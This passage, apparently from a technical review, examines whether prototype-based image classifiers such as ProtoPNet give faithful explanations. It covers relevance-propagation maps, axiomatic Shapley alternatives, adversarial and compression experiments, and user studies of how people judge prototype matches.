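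One remedy is to replace pixels with something less conspicuous than a blank, such as a blurred copy of the same region. Another is ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues that deletes the pixels ranked most relevant from all images and trains a new network on the result, so that images with missing pixels resemble those it was trained on. ROAR suits prototype networks badly because the new network would have new prototypes, so it could not show which pixels the old ones depended on. The test measures how much useful information remains in the images rather than what a particular trained network used.

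*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies methods that assign credit to inputs, lists implausible explanations as the typical failure of methods that alter images in unrealistic ways. It gives occlusion and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, as examples. Switching to a different kind of explanation therefore does not remove the problem if the new one also works by deleting pixels.

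### Axioms instead of experiments

Wolf and colleagues approach faithfulness from the other direction. They start with conditions that any method of assigning credit should meet, and call a method faithful only if it meets all six:

- Sensitivity: if changing a feature changes the output, the feature gets some credit.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same explanations.
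- Completeness: the difference in credit between two inputs adds up to the difference in output.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets no credit.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its explanation is the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that can be exchanged without changing the output get equal credit.

ProtoPNet's last layer meets these conditions because it is linear, but the heatmaps do not. Wolf and colleagues give a two-layer counterexample in which the heatmap violates the dummy condition. Completeness fails because the heatmap shows all 49 positions, while the score comes from only one of them. Cropping to the top 5% violates sensitivity because it removes pixels that had some influence. Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm in the similarity formula, which makes the relation between distances and class totals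 nonlinear.

Their alternative uses Shapley values, which meet all six conditions and come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among players. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added to a group of other pixels, with pixels outside the group set to a neutral baseline value. Suppose the output is 6 with two pixels present, 4 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The first pixel adds 4 if it is added before the second and 5 if it is added after, so its value is 4.5. The second adds 1 or 2, so its value is 1.5, and the two values add up to 6.

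An image of 50,176 pixels has far too many possible groups of pixels to try them all, so Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses an approximation called DASP. It treats a random group of a given size as uncertainty about the input and calculates how the mean and variance pass through the network. One pass replaces a separate pass for each group of that size, and the method averages the results over sizes. An explanation still takes about 90 minutes per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, while PRP takes less than a second on the cards that Gautam and colleagues used.

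ProtoPFaith also requires changes to the network. Wolf and colleagues removed the logarithm, so the last layer receives plain distances, and limited the feature values with a function whose mean and variance they could calculate. The resulting maps spread over most of the picture, often including the background, and Wolf and colleagues conclude that no crop can represent a prototype faithfully. They acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's.

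### Where the thousandfold gain comes from

Wolf and colleagues report that ProtoPFaith outperformed ProtoPNet's heatmaps by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment. The measure, the area over the perturbation curve, comes from another deletion test. They took the training photograph behind each prototype, set its most relevant features to zero one after another, and added up the increases in squared distance between the photograph and the prototype. They write increases as negative numbers, so a lower score is better.

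| Data and network | Heatmap | ProtoPFaith | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNeXt-50 | −0.000446 | −3.72 | about 8,300 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | −0.000223 | −2.85 | about 12,800 |
| Dogs, ResNeXt-50 | −0.001767 | −1.85 | about 1,050 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet | −0.000012 | −31.9 | about 2.7 million |

The ratio is so large because the heatmap's result is almost zero. On a prototype's own photograph, the squared distance starts at exactly zero, and removing pixels that hardly matter leaves it there. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio nearly meaningless. In the two bird networks, ProtoPFaith's result was worse with ResNet-50 than with ResNeXt-50, yet its advantage was larger, at 12,800-fold compared with 8,300-fold, because the heatmap's result was half as large. In the X-ray network with the ratio of 2.7 million, training had collapsed, leaving three distinct prototypes out of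 14.

A tiny distance can also matter in an ordinary ProtoPNet, where a squared distance of 0.028 reduces a perfect score by 61%. Without the logarithm, the same change is only 0.028, and small effects of the heatmap's pixels disappear on that scale.

The results show that ProtoPFaith finds pixels that matter and that the heatmap's top pixels matter very little by comparison. But the test suits ProtoPFaith, because Shapley values estimate the effect of replacing pixels with a baseline, and the test replaces pixels with zero. Wolf and colleagues did not include PRP in the comparison, so the factor of 1,000 is an advantage only over upsampling.

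They also did not check PRP against their axioms, though they note that LRP violates implementation invariance. A small example shows that PRP's rule for convolutions can break the dummy condition as well. Suppose neuron A adds two inputs, neuron B copies the second input, and the output is A − B. The second input cancels out, so the output always equals the first. If both inputs are 1, then A is 2, B is 1 and the output is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores B's negative contribution and passes all the relevance to A, where it is split equally between the two inputs. The second input therefore receives 0.5 although it has no influence. In a network that just copied the first input, the output would be the same, but the first input would receive all the relevance.

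LRP's basic rule gets this case right. It gives A a relevance of 2 and B a relevance of −1, and the second input ends up with 1 − 1 = 0. PRP discards negative relevance, which makes its maps stable but leaves it unable to cancel relevance that an input should not have.

### Rules that forget where they started

The most serious objection to PRP is that this loss builds up over many layers, until the map hardly depends on what it is supposed to explain. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raises this objection against a family of methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the setting PRP uses.

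Passing relevance back through a layer amounts to multiplying the neurons' relevance values by a matrix whose entries are the shares that each neuron gives to each of its inputs. With α = 1 and β = 0, no entry is negative and each neuron's shares sum to 1. Suppose that in every layer the first of two neurons gives 80% of its relevance to the first input and 20% to the second, while the second neuron gives 30% and 70%. The table shows how much relevance reaches the first input, depending on which neuron started with all of it.

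| Layers passed | Start at first neuron | Start at second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 60.04% | 59.94% |

After ten layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens for long products of non-negative matrices in general. Each multiplication mixes the possible results, which pulls them closer together. In the limit, the layers near the output can change only the overall strength of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. Negative entries can prevent this, so methods based on plain gradients do not have the problem.

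Their experiments used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With the α = 1, β = 0 rule on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically the same. They also fed two different lists of random relevances into the last layer and measured how closely the results agreed in earlier layers. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99 in some layer. LRP still converged with α = 2 and β = −1.

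### Whether the objection reaches PRP

Every step in PRP's backward pass is non-negative, including the channel and pixel rules. In ordinary classifiers, practitioners often reduce the convergence problem by using the basic rule for the last dense layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutions. PRP uses this combination but starts below the dense layer, so it includes only the part that converges. Gautam and colleagues cite Sixt and colleagues among earlier evaluations of explanations but do not discuss whether the finding applies to PRP.

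PRP's backward pass uses a match's similarity score, its grid position and the share of each of the 128 channels. The score affects only the strength of the map. Convergence threatens the channel shares most, because every convolution mixes the channels.

Information about position is better preserved. A convolution with a 3 by 3 window passes relevance only to neighbouring positions, and one with a 1 by 1 window, like the two layers that ProtoPNet adds to its backbone, does not move it. Sixt and colleagues confirm that with 1 by 1 windows the convergence stays within each position. When they explained a ResNet-50 classifier, an averaging layer gave every position the same relevance at the start. PRP skips that layer and starts from a single position, so it begins with information about position that the backward pass can keep or lose. Three 3 by 3 convolutions are enough to spread relevance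 from the middle of a 7 by 7 grid to its edges. The last stage of a ResNet-34 has more than three, though connections that skip layers keep some of the relevance in place.

So the objection probably applies to PRP in a weaker form. A map can still show roughly where a match came from, but it may not show what distinguished that prototype from others. If a clay-colored sparrow prototype and a Brewer's sparrow prototype both match best at the same grid position, their maps may look alike even if one responds to the crown and the other to the cheek. Even without convergence, this would be true when the matches are close, because PRP's channel rule then gives all channels nearly equal shares.

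According to the PRP maps, all ten stop-sign prototypes had learned the yellow square. But if the rule tends to highlight whatever strongly activates the network near the best position, a bright square on a stop sign could appear in every map, whether or not every prototype's score depends on it. The experiments that deleted prototypes cannot rule this out. Gautam and colleagues could check by making the same maps for a network trained on clean signs. If those maps also highlighted the square, its presence in the original ten would be much weaker evidence that the prototypes had learned it.

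Good results in deletion tests don't refute the objection. A map that marked every pixel that feeds into a grid position would pass, because masking those pixels would disturb the match for any prototype. A stricter test would delete the pixels marked by one prototype's map and compare the drop in that prototype's score with the drop in another prototype's score at the same position. If the map is faithful, its own prototype's score should drop more.

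### Replies from the developers of LRP

Much of the debate has concerned a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned. Sixt and colleagues found that the α = 1, β = 0 rule fails this check. Xu-Darme and colleagues left guided backpropagation, a related method, out of their comparison because it had failed the check in the original study. That study reported no results for PRP's rule, and Xu-Darme and colleagues kept PRP without running the check themselves.

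Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, defend such methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, and found that several versions of LRP identified important regions much better than gradient methods did, even though the gradient methods do better on the sanity check. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' results, PRP likewise usually beat SmoothGrad, a gradient method to which the convergence problem does not apply.

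Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the check may mislead. One is noise. Researchers usually compare two maps with a similarity measure that depends on how they vary together, and two maps of unrelated noise score close to zero. Gradient maps are noisy, so they appear to change a great deal when the weights change. A method could improve its result on the check just by adding noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, the output cannot depend on the grass, whatever the weights above, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Larger activations also tend to keep contributing more. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, there is only about a 3% chance that random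 weights will make the weaker group contribute more to a neuron. In ResNets, the skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class totals before and after were still clearly correlated.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by the sanity check, but Binder and colleagues still accept it as a yes-or-no test. If a change in the weights changes the network's behaviour, the explanation should change too. They also admit that deletion tests rely on partly implausible images and that the results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels.

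Their arguments do not refute the central finding of Sixt and colleagues. The cat and spaniel maps came from one network with its weights unchanged, so neither noise nor leftover structure from training can explain why they matched. The same is true of the experiment with random relevances. The good results for LRP also do not automatically extend to PRP, because the version of LRP that Binder and colleagues describe in detail adapts β to each neuron and so keeps some negative relevance.

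The sanity check also needs adapting for PRP. Randomising ProtoPNet's last layer should not change a PRP map, because the similarity scores don't depend on that layer. Randomising the top of the backbone would change the latent patches and probably move the best match, so the maps would differ even if the backward rule ignored the upper layers. The test would therefore have to keep the position of the explained patch fixed. Neither Gautam and colleagues nor Xu-Darme and colleagues report such a test.

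*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps as showing the information from the input that the network used, rather than scoring how much each pixel mattered. It uses this interpretation to explain why the methods barely react to changed weights yet have succeeded in detecting spurious correlations. On this reading, a PRP map can still help a user find a watermark, but the user should not treat a pixel's relevance as its share of 6.499. Sixt and colleagues also recommended re-examining deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind PRP's rule for pixels, and Sixt and Landgraf did so in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022).

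### How later studies use PRP

PRP has become a tool for comparing prototype networks. Schlinge and colleagues relied on it even for ProtoPool and PIPNet, which the deletion tests had not covered. Wider testing is harder because each team publishes its own code. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that brings such models into one framework so that researchers can apply the same measures to all of them.

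*ProtoMask* (2025) uses PRP to compare a new network with older ones. In its examples, the maps for PIPNet and ProtoPool each highlighted a single attribute, such as the feather pattern or the grass in the background, while ProtoPNet's map was scattered over the picture. The scatter could mean that ProtoPNet's prototype draws on many parts of the picture, or that the map is inaccurate. *ProtoMask* allows for such inaccuracy and reduces its effect by restricting each picture in advance to one part of the object, such as the bird's head.

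## Whether closeness in feature space is visual likeness

Even a perfect map of the pixels behind a match would show only which parts of the images the network compared. If it compared one woodpecker's head with another, the two heads might still look different to a person, or look alike in a way that did not affect their similarity score.

Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that prototype networks assume that the backbone preserves visual cues such as colour and shape, and that vectors close together come from parts that look alike. ProtoPNet's training enforces neither assumption. The only semantic information its cluster and separation losses use is the species label, although Chen and colleagues wrote that these losses shape the latent space into "a semantically meaningful clustering structure".

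### Why the explanation seems to need agreement

Hoffmann and colleagues built an argument on this gap. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model is interpretable only if its explanations use terms that people understand and also match the model's internal reasoning.
2. ProtoPNet explains a classification by pointing to pairs of similar parts. People explain their judgements this way too, but it works only if both sides find the parts similar for the same reasons.
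3. If the network's reasons differ from the user's, the user would have to make sense of the feature vectors themselves. Those come from an ordinary convolutional backbone, which nobody considers interpretable.
4. ProtoPNet is therefore interpretable only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person.

The last step equates closeness in feature space with visual likeness, so it can fail in two ways. The network can give a high score to two patches that look different to people, or a low score to two patches that look the same. Hoffmann and colleagues designed an experiment to produce each failure.

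### A head prototype that matches a stomach

For the experiment on high scores without visible likeness, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones. They took a test photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. Then they used projected gradient descent, the method behind the spatial misalignment benchmark, to search for slight noise that would maximise

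(average similarity at the new position) − (average similarity at the original position)

The noise covered only part of the photograph and changed no pixel value by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 3%, which is too little for a person to notice.

In the published examples, the network still chose the right species after the change, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach best. In one case the stomach scored higher than the head had before. The altered photographs reached scores of 4 or more, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high.

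To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks and tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes in each photograph. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The test was lenient, because a photograph counted as a success if any one of the five matches moved anywhere else in the grid. The percentages therefore show how easily matches move, but they don't measure how often a head can be made to match a stomach.

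The experiment also doesn't fully separate likeness from location. In a ResNet, the latent patch at the stomach can depend on every pixel in the photograph, including those of the head. The noise might have worked by making that patch carry more information about the head. The network would then still have been comparing a head with a head, and the heatmap would have marked the wrong place. A relevance map of the altered photograph could help show whether this happened.

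Either way, closeness in feature space is not equivalent to visual likeness. The stomach looks the same to a person before and after the noise is added, but its similarity to the head prototype changes greatly.

### Compressed photographs

The other experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed their training photographs to 20% quality, left the other species' photographs unchanged and trained new ProtoPNets on the result. A similar difference between species could arise by accident, without an adversary, if a dataset combined photographs from several sources.

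Hoffmann and colleagues then gave each network compressed test photographs of the affected species, noted which prototype scored highest, and repeated the measurement on the uncompressed originals. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but in the published examples the scores fell sharply without compression. Some scores fell more than others, and among the 75 highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph, the top few generally lost their places. A user would therefore have seen different prototypes cited as the main evidence for what looked like the same picture.

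The table shows the percentage of test photographs that the networks classified correctly. "Matching" means that the same 100 species were compressed in the test set as in training. The last two columns show results for a remedy that Hoffmann and colleagues tried, in which every training photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

| Backbone | Ordinary training, clean test | Half the species compressed, matching test | Half the species compressed, clean test | Random compression, matching test | Random compression, clean test |
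|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

On matching test photographs, the networks trained with compression scored 2.6 to 4.7 points higher than those trained normally. This makes sense because the traces of compression rule out half the species.

Accuracy on clean photographs fell to between 45% and 50% overall, but it fell further for the species whose photographs had been compressed. Photographs of the other half of the species were never compressed, so their test photographs did not change. If accuracy on those unaffected species was about the same as on the matching test set as a whole, accuracy on the affected species must have fallen to roughly 9% with ResNet-18, 10% with ResNet-34 and 18% with VGG-19.

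The explanations did not show that compression had contributed to the score. A user would have seen a head beside a similar head and agreed that they looked alike. A better map of the pixels would not have helped much. PRP could expose the yellow square and the watermark because each occupied a particular place, but traces of compression run through the whole picture, including the bird's head. A map could correctly mark the head without showing what the network had responded to there.

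One can object that the network did nothing unusual, since compression predicted the species in its training data and any classifier would probably have learned to use it. That makes this a Clever Hans problem as much as a problem with prototypes. But Hoffmann and colleagues stress that this is also why the experiment matters in practice. They suspect that other kinds of noise, such as those typical of MRI and ultrasound scans, would have similar effects.

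### What the remedies cost

Random compression during training removed most of the problem with little loss of accuracy. The gap between compressed and clean test photographs shrank from more than 30 points to less than two. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on clean photographs rose by 0.6 points with ResNet-18 and fell by 1.9 with ResNet-34 and 0.1 with VGG-19. The scores of the top prototypes also became much steadier, though Hoffmann and colleagues say some instability remained. This method works only if someone knows about the artifact in advance and can reproduce it.

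Adversarial training, a broader remedy, adds damaging noise to the training photographs so that the network learns to classify them correctly despite it. The head-on-stomach noise moves matches without changing the predicted species, so it was unclear whether this training would help. The table shows the results. "Accuracy under attack" is the percentage of photographs that the network still classified correctly when noise of the same strength was designed to change the predicted species instead of a match.

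| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on clean photographs (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Photographs with a moved match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by about two thirds but lowered accuracy by 19.5 points with ResNet-18 and 20.8 with ResNet-34. Few people would accept that drop in a bird classifier whose main attraction is that it explains its predictions without losing much accuracy. The reduction in the success rate may also be slightly overstated. Each network was tested on 200 photographs that it had classified correctly, so the photographs for the adversarially trained networks came from a smaller and probably easier set.

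### Is full agreement necessary?

The equivalence is a very strict standard because it covers every possible pair of patches, including pairs nobody will see outside an experiment. No two people would meet it either, since people disagree about which things look alike. A defender of ProtoPNet could reasonably ask only that, on the photographs the network will actually be given, parts with high scores look alike to its users.

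Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusions are closer to this position than their equivalence suggests. They describe their paper as a call for caution, and write that ProtoPNets usually produce decisions that people can understand, that they do not dispute the general usefulness of prototypes, and that the failure under adversarial noise is "not overly surprising". They consider the flaws fairly harmless in bird pictures, where people can easily spot them. They worry about fields such as medical imaging, where a doctor might hope to learn something new about a disease from the matches and would be less able to notice a wrong one.

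The head-on-stomach experiment is a much weaker objection if closeness in feature space has to match visual likeness only on ordinary photographs, because nobody tunes the noise in an ordinary photograph to move a match. The compression experiment still applies wherever a network might receive pictures from a new camera, hospital or website. What counts as an ordinary photograph depends on where people use the network, and they often don't know in advance how its pictures will differ from the training data.

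The weaker requirement also fails to support the second step of the original argument, which needs the person and the network to have the same reasons for their verdicts. The equivalence requires only that the verdicts match. If the two agreed about every conceivable pair of patches, including pairs that differed only in colour or only in texture, they would almost certainly be relying on the same features. But in ordinary photographs these features occur together. A person who goes by the outline of a cardinal's head and a network that goes by its colour would agree on almost every cardinal, and would disagree only in cases such as a red bird with a differently shaped head.

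Current benchmarks mostly test the weaker kind of agreement. *OPAL* (2026), which describes a prototype network trained with labelled bird parts, reports consistency alongside the stability measure described earlier. Consistency is high if a prototype matches the same labelled part across test photographs of its own species. A prototype that always matched the head would score well on both measures, whether it responded to the head's shape or its colour. Consistency also leaves out the red bird with a different head, because it is calculated only on the prototype's own species.

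### A weakness of prototypes or of all deep networks?

Under the standard training in the table above, noise aimed at the species prediction reduced accuracy to zero for both backbones, so the matches were no more fragile than the classifications. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) similarly reports that a prototype model trained on ballot images was as vulnerable as ordinary classifiers, judged by accuracy alone. The weakness comes from the backbone, which prototype networks share with other deep networks.

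That defence is sound but limited. Hoffmann and colleagues concede that both kinds of noise are known weak spots of neural networks. But these are also weaknesses of ProtoPNet's explanation, which, unlike an ordinary classifier, depends on the claim that the network's features match human perception, because only the distance between two vectors connects the two pictures a user sees.

### Colour, shape or texture?

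Even when two parts obviously look alike, a user can't tell which aspect of them produced the score. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to measure this. They make five altered versions of a photograph, each with one visual characteristic weakened or changed:

- For hue, they shift all the colours, so that a blue bird turns purple.
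- For saturation, they average the photograph with a greyscale copy.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bend it by shifting its pixels along a wave in both directions.
- For texture, they apply a noise filter that smooths out fine patterns such as feathers but keeps the bird's outline.

The local importance of a characteristic is the fall in the similarity score:

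importance = (score of the original) − (score of the altered version)

If turning the bird purple lowers a match's score from 5 to 2, hue has an importance of 3 for that match. Both scores come from the same grid position, so the match can't move elsewhere.

A prototype's global importance scores are averages over all the training photographs. Nauta and colleagues weight each photograph by its original similarity score, because a plain average would be misleading. Most photographs don't contain the prototype's part, and changing their colours hardly affects a score that was already low. If one photograph scores 6 and loses 2 points when its hue changes, while another scores 0.5 and loses nothing, the plain average loss is 1 and the weighted average is 1.85.

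Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone that classified 78.3% of the bird photographs correctly. Some results matched what a person would guess from the pictures, such as a yellow prototype for which hue mattered most. Others did not, such as the scores for a prototype that showed red webbed feet. These indicated that hue mattered a great deal and shape very little, although a person might think the prototype stood for webbed feet in general. The photographs of other species that matched it best showed feet that were red but not webbed.

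Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue had little importance for it. It matched birds with black eyes that shared its pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour on another species because both were dotted. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked almost the same to a person but depended on different characteristics: one mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

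These examples are the best evidence that people and the model can agree on ordinary photographs for different reasons. Anyone would accept a match between two red eyes, but would then wrongly expect a bird with a black eye to score low. The checks against other species strengthen the evidence from the importance scores, because the results matched what was expected from those scores. However, Nauta and colleagues selected the examples and did not count how many of the 2,000 prototypes were misleading in this way.

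### How far to trust the importance scores

Nauta and colleagues adjusted each of the five alterations until it moved the latent patches by the same average distance, because otherwise the harshest one would always seem the most important. But if a network hardly reacted to saturation, this procedure would change the saturation more until it did. The scores are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for deciding whether the network as a whole relies more on hue or on saturation. Across all prototypes, importance varied most for hue, shape and texture, and stayed small for contrast and saturation.

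ProtoPNet's logarithm also distorts the scores. Suppose a change of hue adds 0.01 to the squared distance between a patch and a prototype. The similarity score would fall by about 2 for the woodpecker's head, where the distance starts at about 0.0014, but by less than 0.09 for a weaker match that starts at 0.1. The same movement in feature space makes hue look more than 20 times as important for the closer match, so importance scores from matches of different strength are hard to compare.

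As Xu-Darme and colleagues note, the method alters the entire photograph, so its results do not depend on where the match is. This avoids the unreliable heatmaps, but it also means that a high importance for hue could come from the sky or leaves around the bird, if the latent patch draws on them. Combining the method with a relevance map would help, for example by changing the hue only in the areas the map marks as the source of the match.

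There is no correct answer to compare the scores with. Nauta and colleagues point out that they can't ask people what matters, because the question is what matters to the network. Instead they computed the global scores again from the test photographs and concluded that the results generalise. They report no significant difference between the two sets of scores by Welch's t-test, but the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally indicate a difference. They also acknowledge that the alterations can overlap, since smoothing the texture may change the shape slightly.

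Other researchers have tried to show the reason for a match instead of measuring it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, represent each prototype by several training patches. If the patches have different shapes but are all the same shade of blue, the user can guess that the match depends on colour. LucidPPN separates texture from colour within the network, using greyscale prototypes for texture and low-resolution prototypes for colour, according to *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024).

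Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks in *This looks like what?* and found that these approaches help only in part. A user shown several patches still has to work out what they have in common, and separating colour leaves shape and texture mixed together. A vision-language model could caption each match, for example as "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring", but the caption would describe what that second model detects in the picture. Elhadri and colleagues think that making controlled changes to the image, as Nauta and colleagues did, is more faithful to the network.

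### Birds classified with car prototypes

A prototype network can classify birds well even if its prototypes don't resemble birds. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed this in *Birds look like cars* by replacing the bird prototypes in ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer backbone, with prototypes taken from photographs of cars. The table gives ProtoViT's accuracy on test photographs of birds, averaged over five runs, with three sources of prototypes.

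| Backbone | Birds from the training data (%) | Birds of other species (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points and did as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds. The matches included a black wing with a black car door and a bird's belly with a headlight. For one least auklet, a small seabird, the strongest evidence was the similarity between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. ProtoViT sums the cosines of the angles between up to four pairs of vectors, so this score corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.81. Measuring angles instead of distances therefore does not guarantee visual likeness either.

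A likely reason is that prototypes can work as reference points whether or not they resemble anything in the picture. A traveller can work out where she is from her distances to several landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. In the same way, similarities to 2,000 fixed vectors can carry enough information to separate 200 species, even if the vectors came from cars.

The result is strong evidence that a network's accuracy is no guide to whether its prototypes look like what they match. It is weaker evidence about unaltered prototype networks, because Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes on purpose, and the original ProtoViT might still match wings with wings. Their broader conclusion, that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", also needs evidence from unaltered networks, such as the misleading feet and eyes that Nauta and colleagues found.

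Users would probably notice whole cars in an explanation of a bird, but they would be much less likely to notice prototypes from the wrong birds, which lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.8 points. Even a car can be hard to recognize in a small crop, since a patch of glossy black could be a wing or a door. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find a resemblance when an explanation presents two patches as similar, and they admit that their own readings of the car matches are guesses of this kind. The next section describes user experiments that test how strong this tendency is.

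### Training for visual likeness

If species labels alone don't teach a network what looks alike, its training needs something else. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) attribute the gap found by Hoffmann and colleagues to the assumption that images of the same class share the same prototypes. They illustrate this with cartoons in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network trained to match all the happy pictures to the same prototypes could learn a single prototype for both suns and dogs. It would then classify every cartoon correctly while treating a sun and a dog as alike.

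PIP-Net's training therefore begins without class labels. The program alters each picture in two ways, chosen so that people would still consider the results similar, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. The network then learns the species while continuing to train on the altered pairs.

Nauta and colleagues measured the purity of each prototype, meaning how often its ten best-matching patches contained the centre of the same labelled bird part. On test photographs, with ResNet backbones, average purity was 0.65 for PIP-Net, 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. With ConvNeXt, a newer backbone, PIP-Net reached 0.93.

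This is a large improvement, but it doesn't clearly confirm their diagnosis. After the first stage, before PIP-Net had seen any species labels, its purity was 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. Adding the labels more than doubled the first figure and raised the second by more than half. Class labels therefore don't damage prototypes by themselves, and may help by steering the network towards parts of the bird. The large difference between the two backbones suggests that much of the gain comes from the backbone.

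Purity depends on location as well as likeness. It is based on whether a labelled part lies inside the displayed patch, so a misplaced patch lowers the score even if the prototype responds to a single part. ProtoTree has by far the lowest purity, and its heatmaps also failed worst in the deletion test. PIP-Net has an advantage here because its grid is finer, with 26 or 28 positions on each side instead of 7. Purity also counts a red head and a black head as the same part, though they look different. Conversely, Nauta and colleagues note that a prototype for anything bright blue would make sense to people but get a low purity score.

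Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often find PIP-Net prototypes that combine several visual concepts, and proposes a way to split them. Elhadri and colleagues say the gap between the similarity that networks compute and the similarity that people perceive is unresolved. Part of the reason may be that only three of the 53 papers in their review were analyses, while 45 proposed or applied methods.

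*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures likeness more directly, by comparing each test image with the prototypes that the network selected for it. It replaces human judges with LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to approximate human judgements of how similar two images look. By these measures, its prototypes resembled the test images more closely than any rival's did on five datasets, with an average improvement of 17.06% over the best rival. However, both formulas compare features from deep networks, so they may share some of the flaws they are meant to detect. A good score also shows only that the images look alike, not which features the network matched. For example, two pictures of red eyes would score well even if the network had matched the stripes around the eyes.

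## What people make of prototype matches

Finding out whether an explanation makes sense to people or helps them judge a network requires testing it with people. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe in *HIVE* as the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They also tested two methods without prototypes: Grad-CAM, which adds a heatmap to an ordinary classifier, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image. For each combination of method and task, they recruited 50 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

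In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct one, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table gives the results for bird photographs, and its last column covers only those that the network classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Correct class chosen from four (%) |
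|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people somewhat. Participants believed its correct predictions 19.6 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, the widest gap of the four methods, and in the distinction task they did twice as well as guessing. But they still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to see an explanation as support for the accompanying answer. No group judged predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations added to a general readiness to trust the computer. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, because the class names were hidden.

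Grad-CAM did much better than ProtoPNet in the distinction task, but the comparison is uneven. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoPNet's explanations to show only the matched pairs of image regions. If participants had also seen the similarity scores and weights, they could have found the network's choice by adding up the weighted scores.

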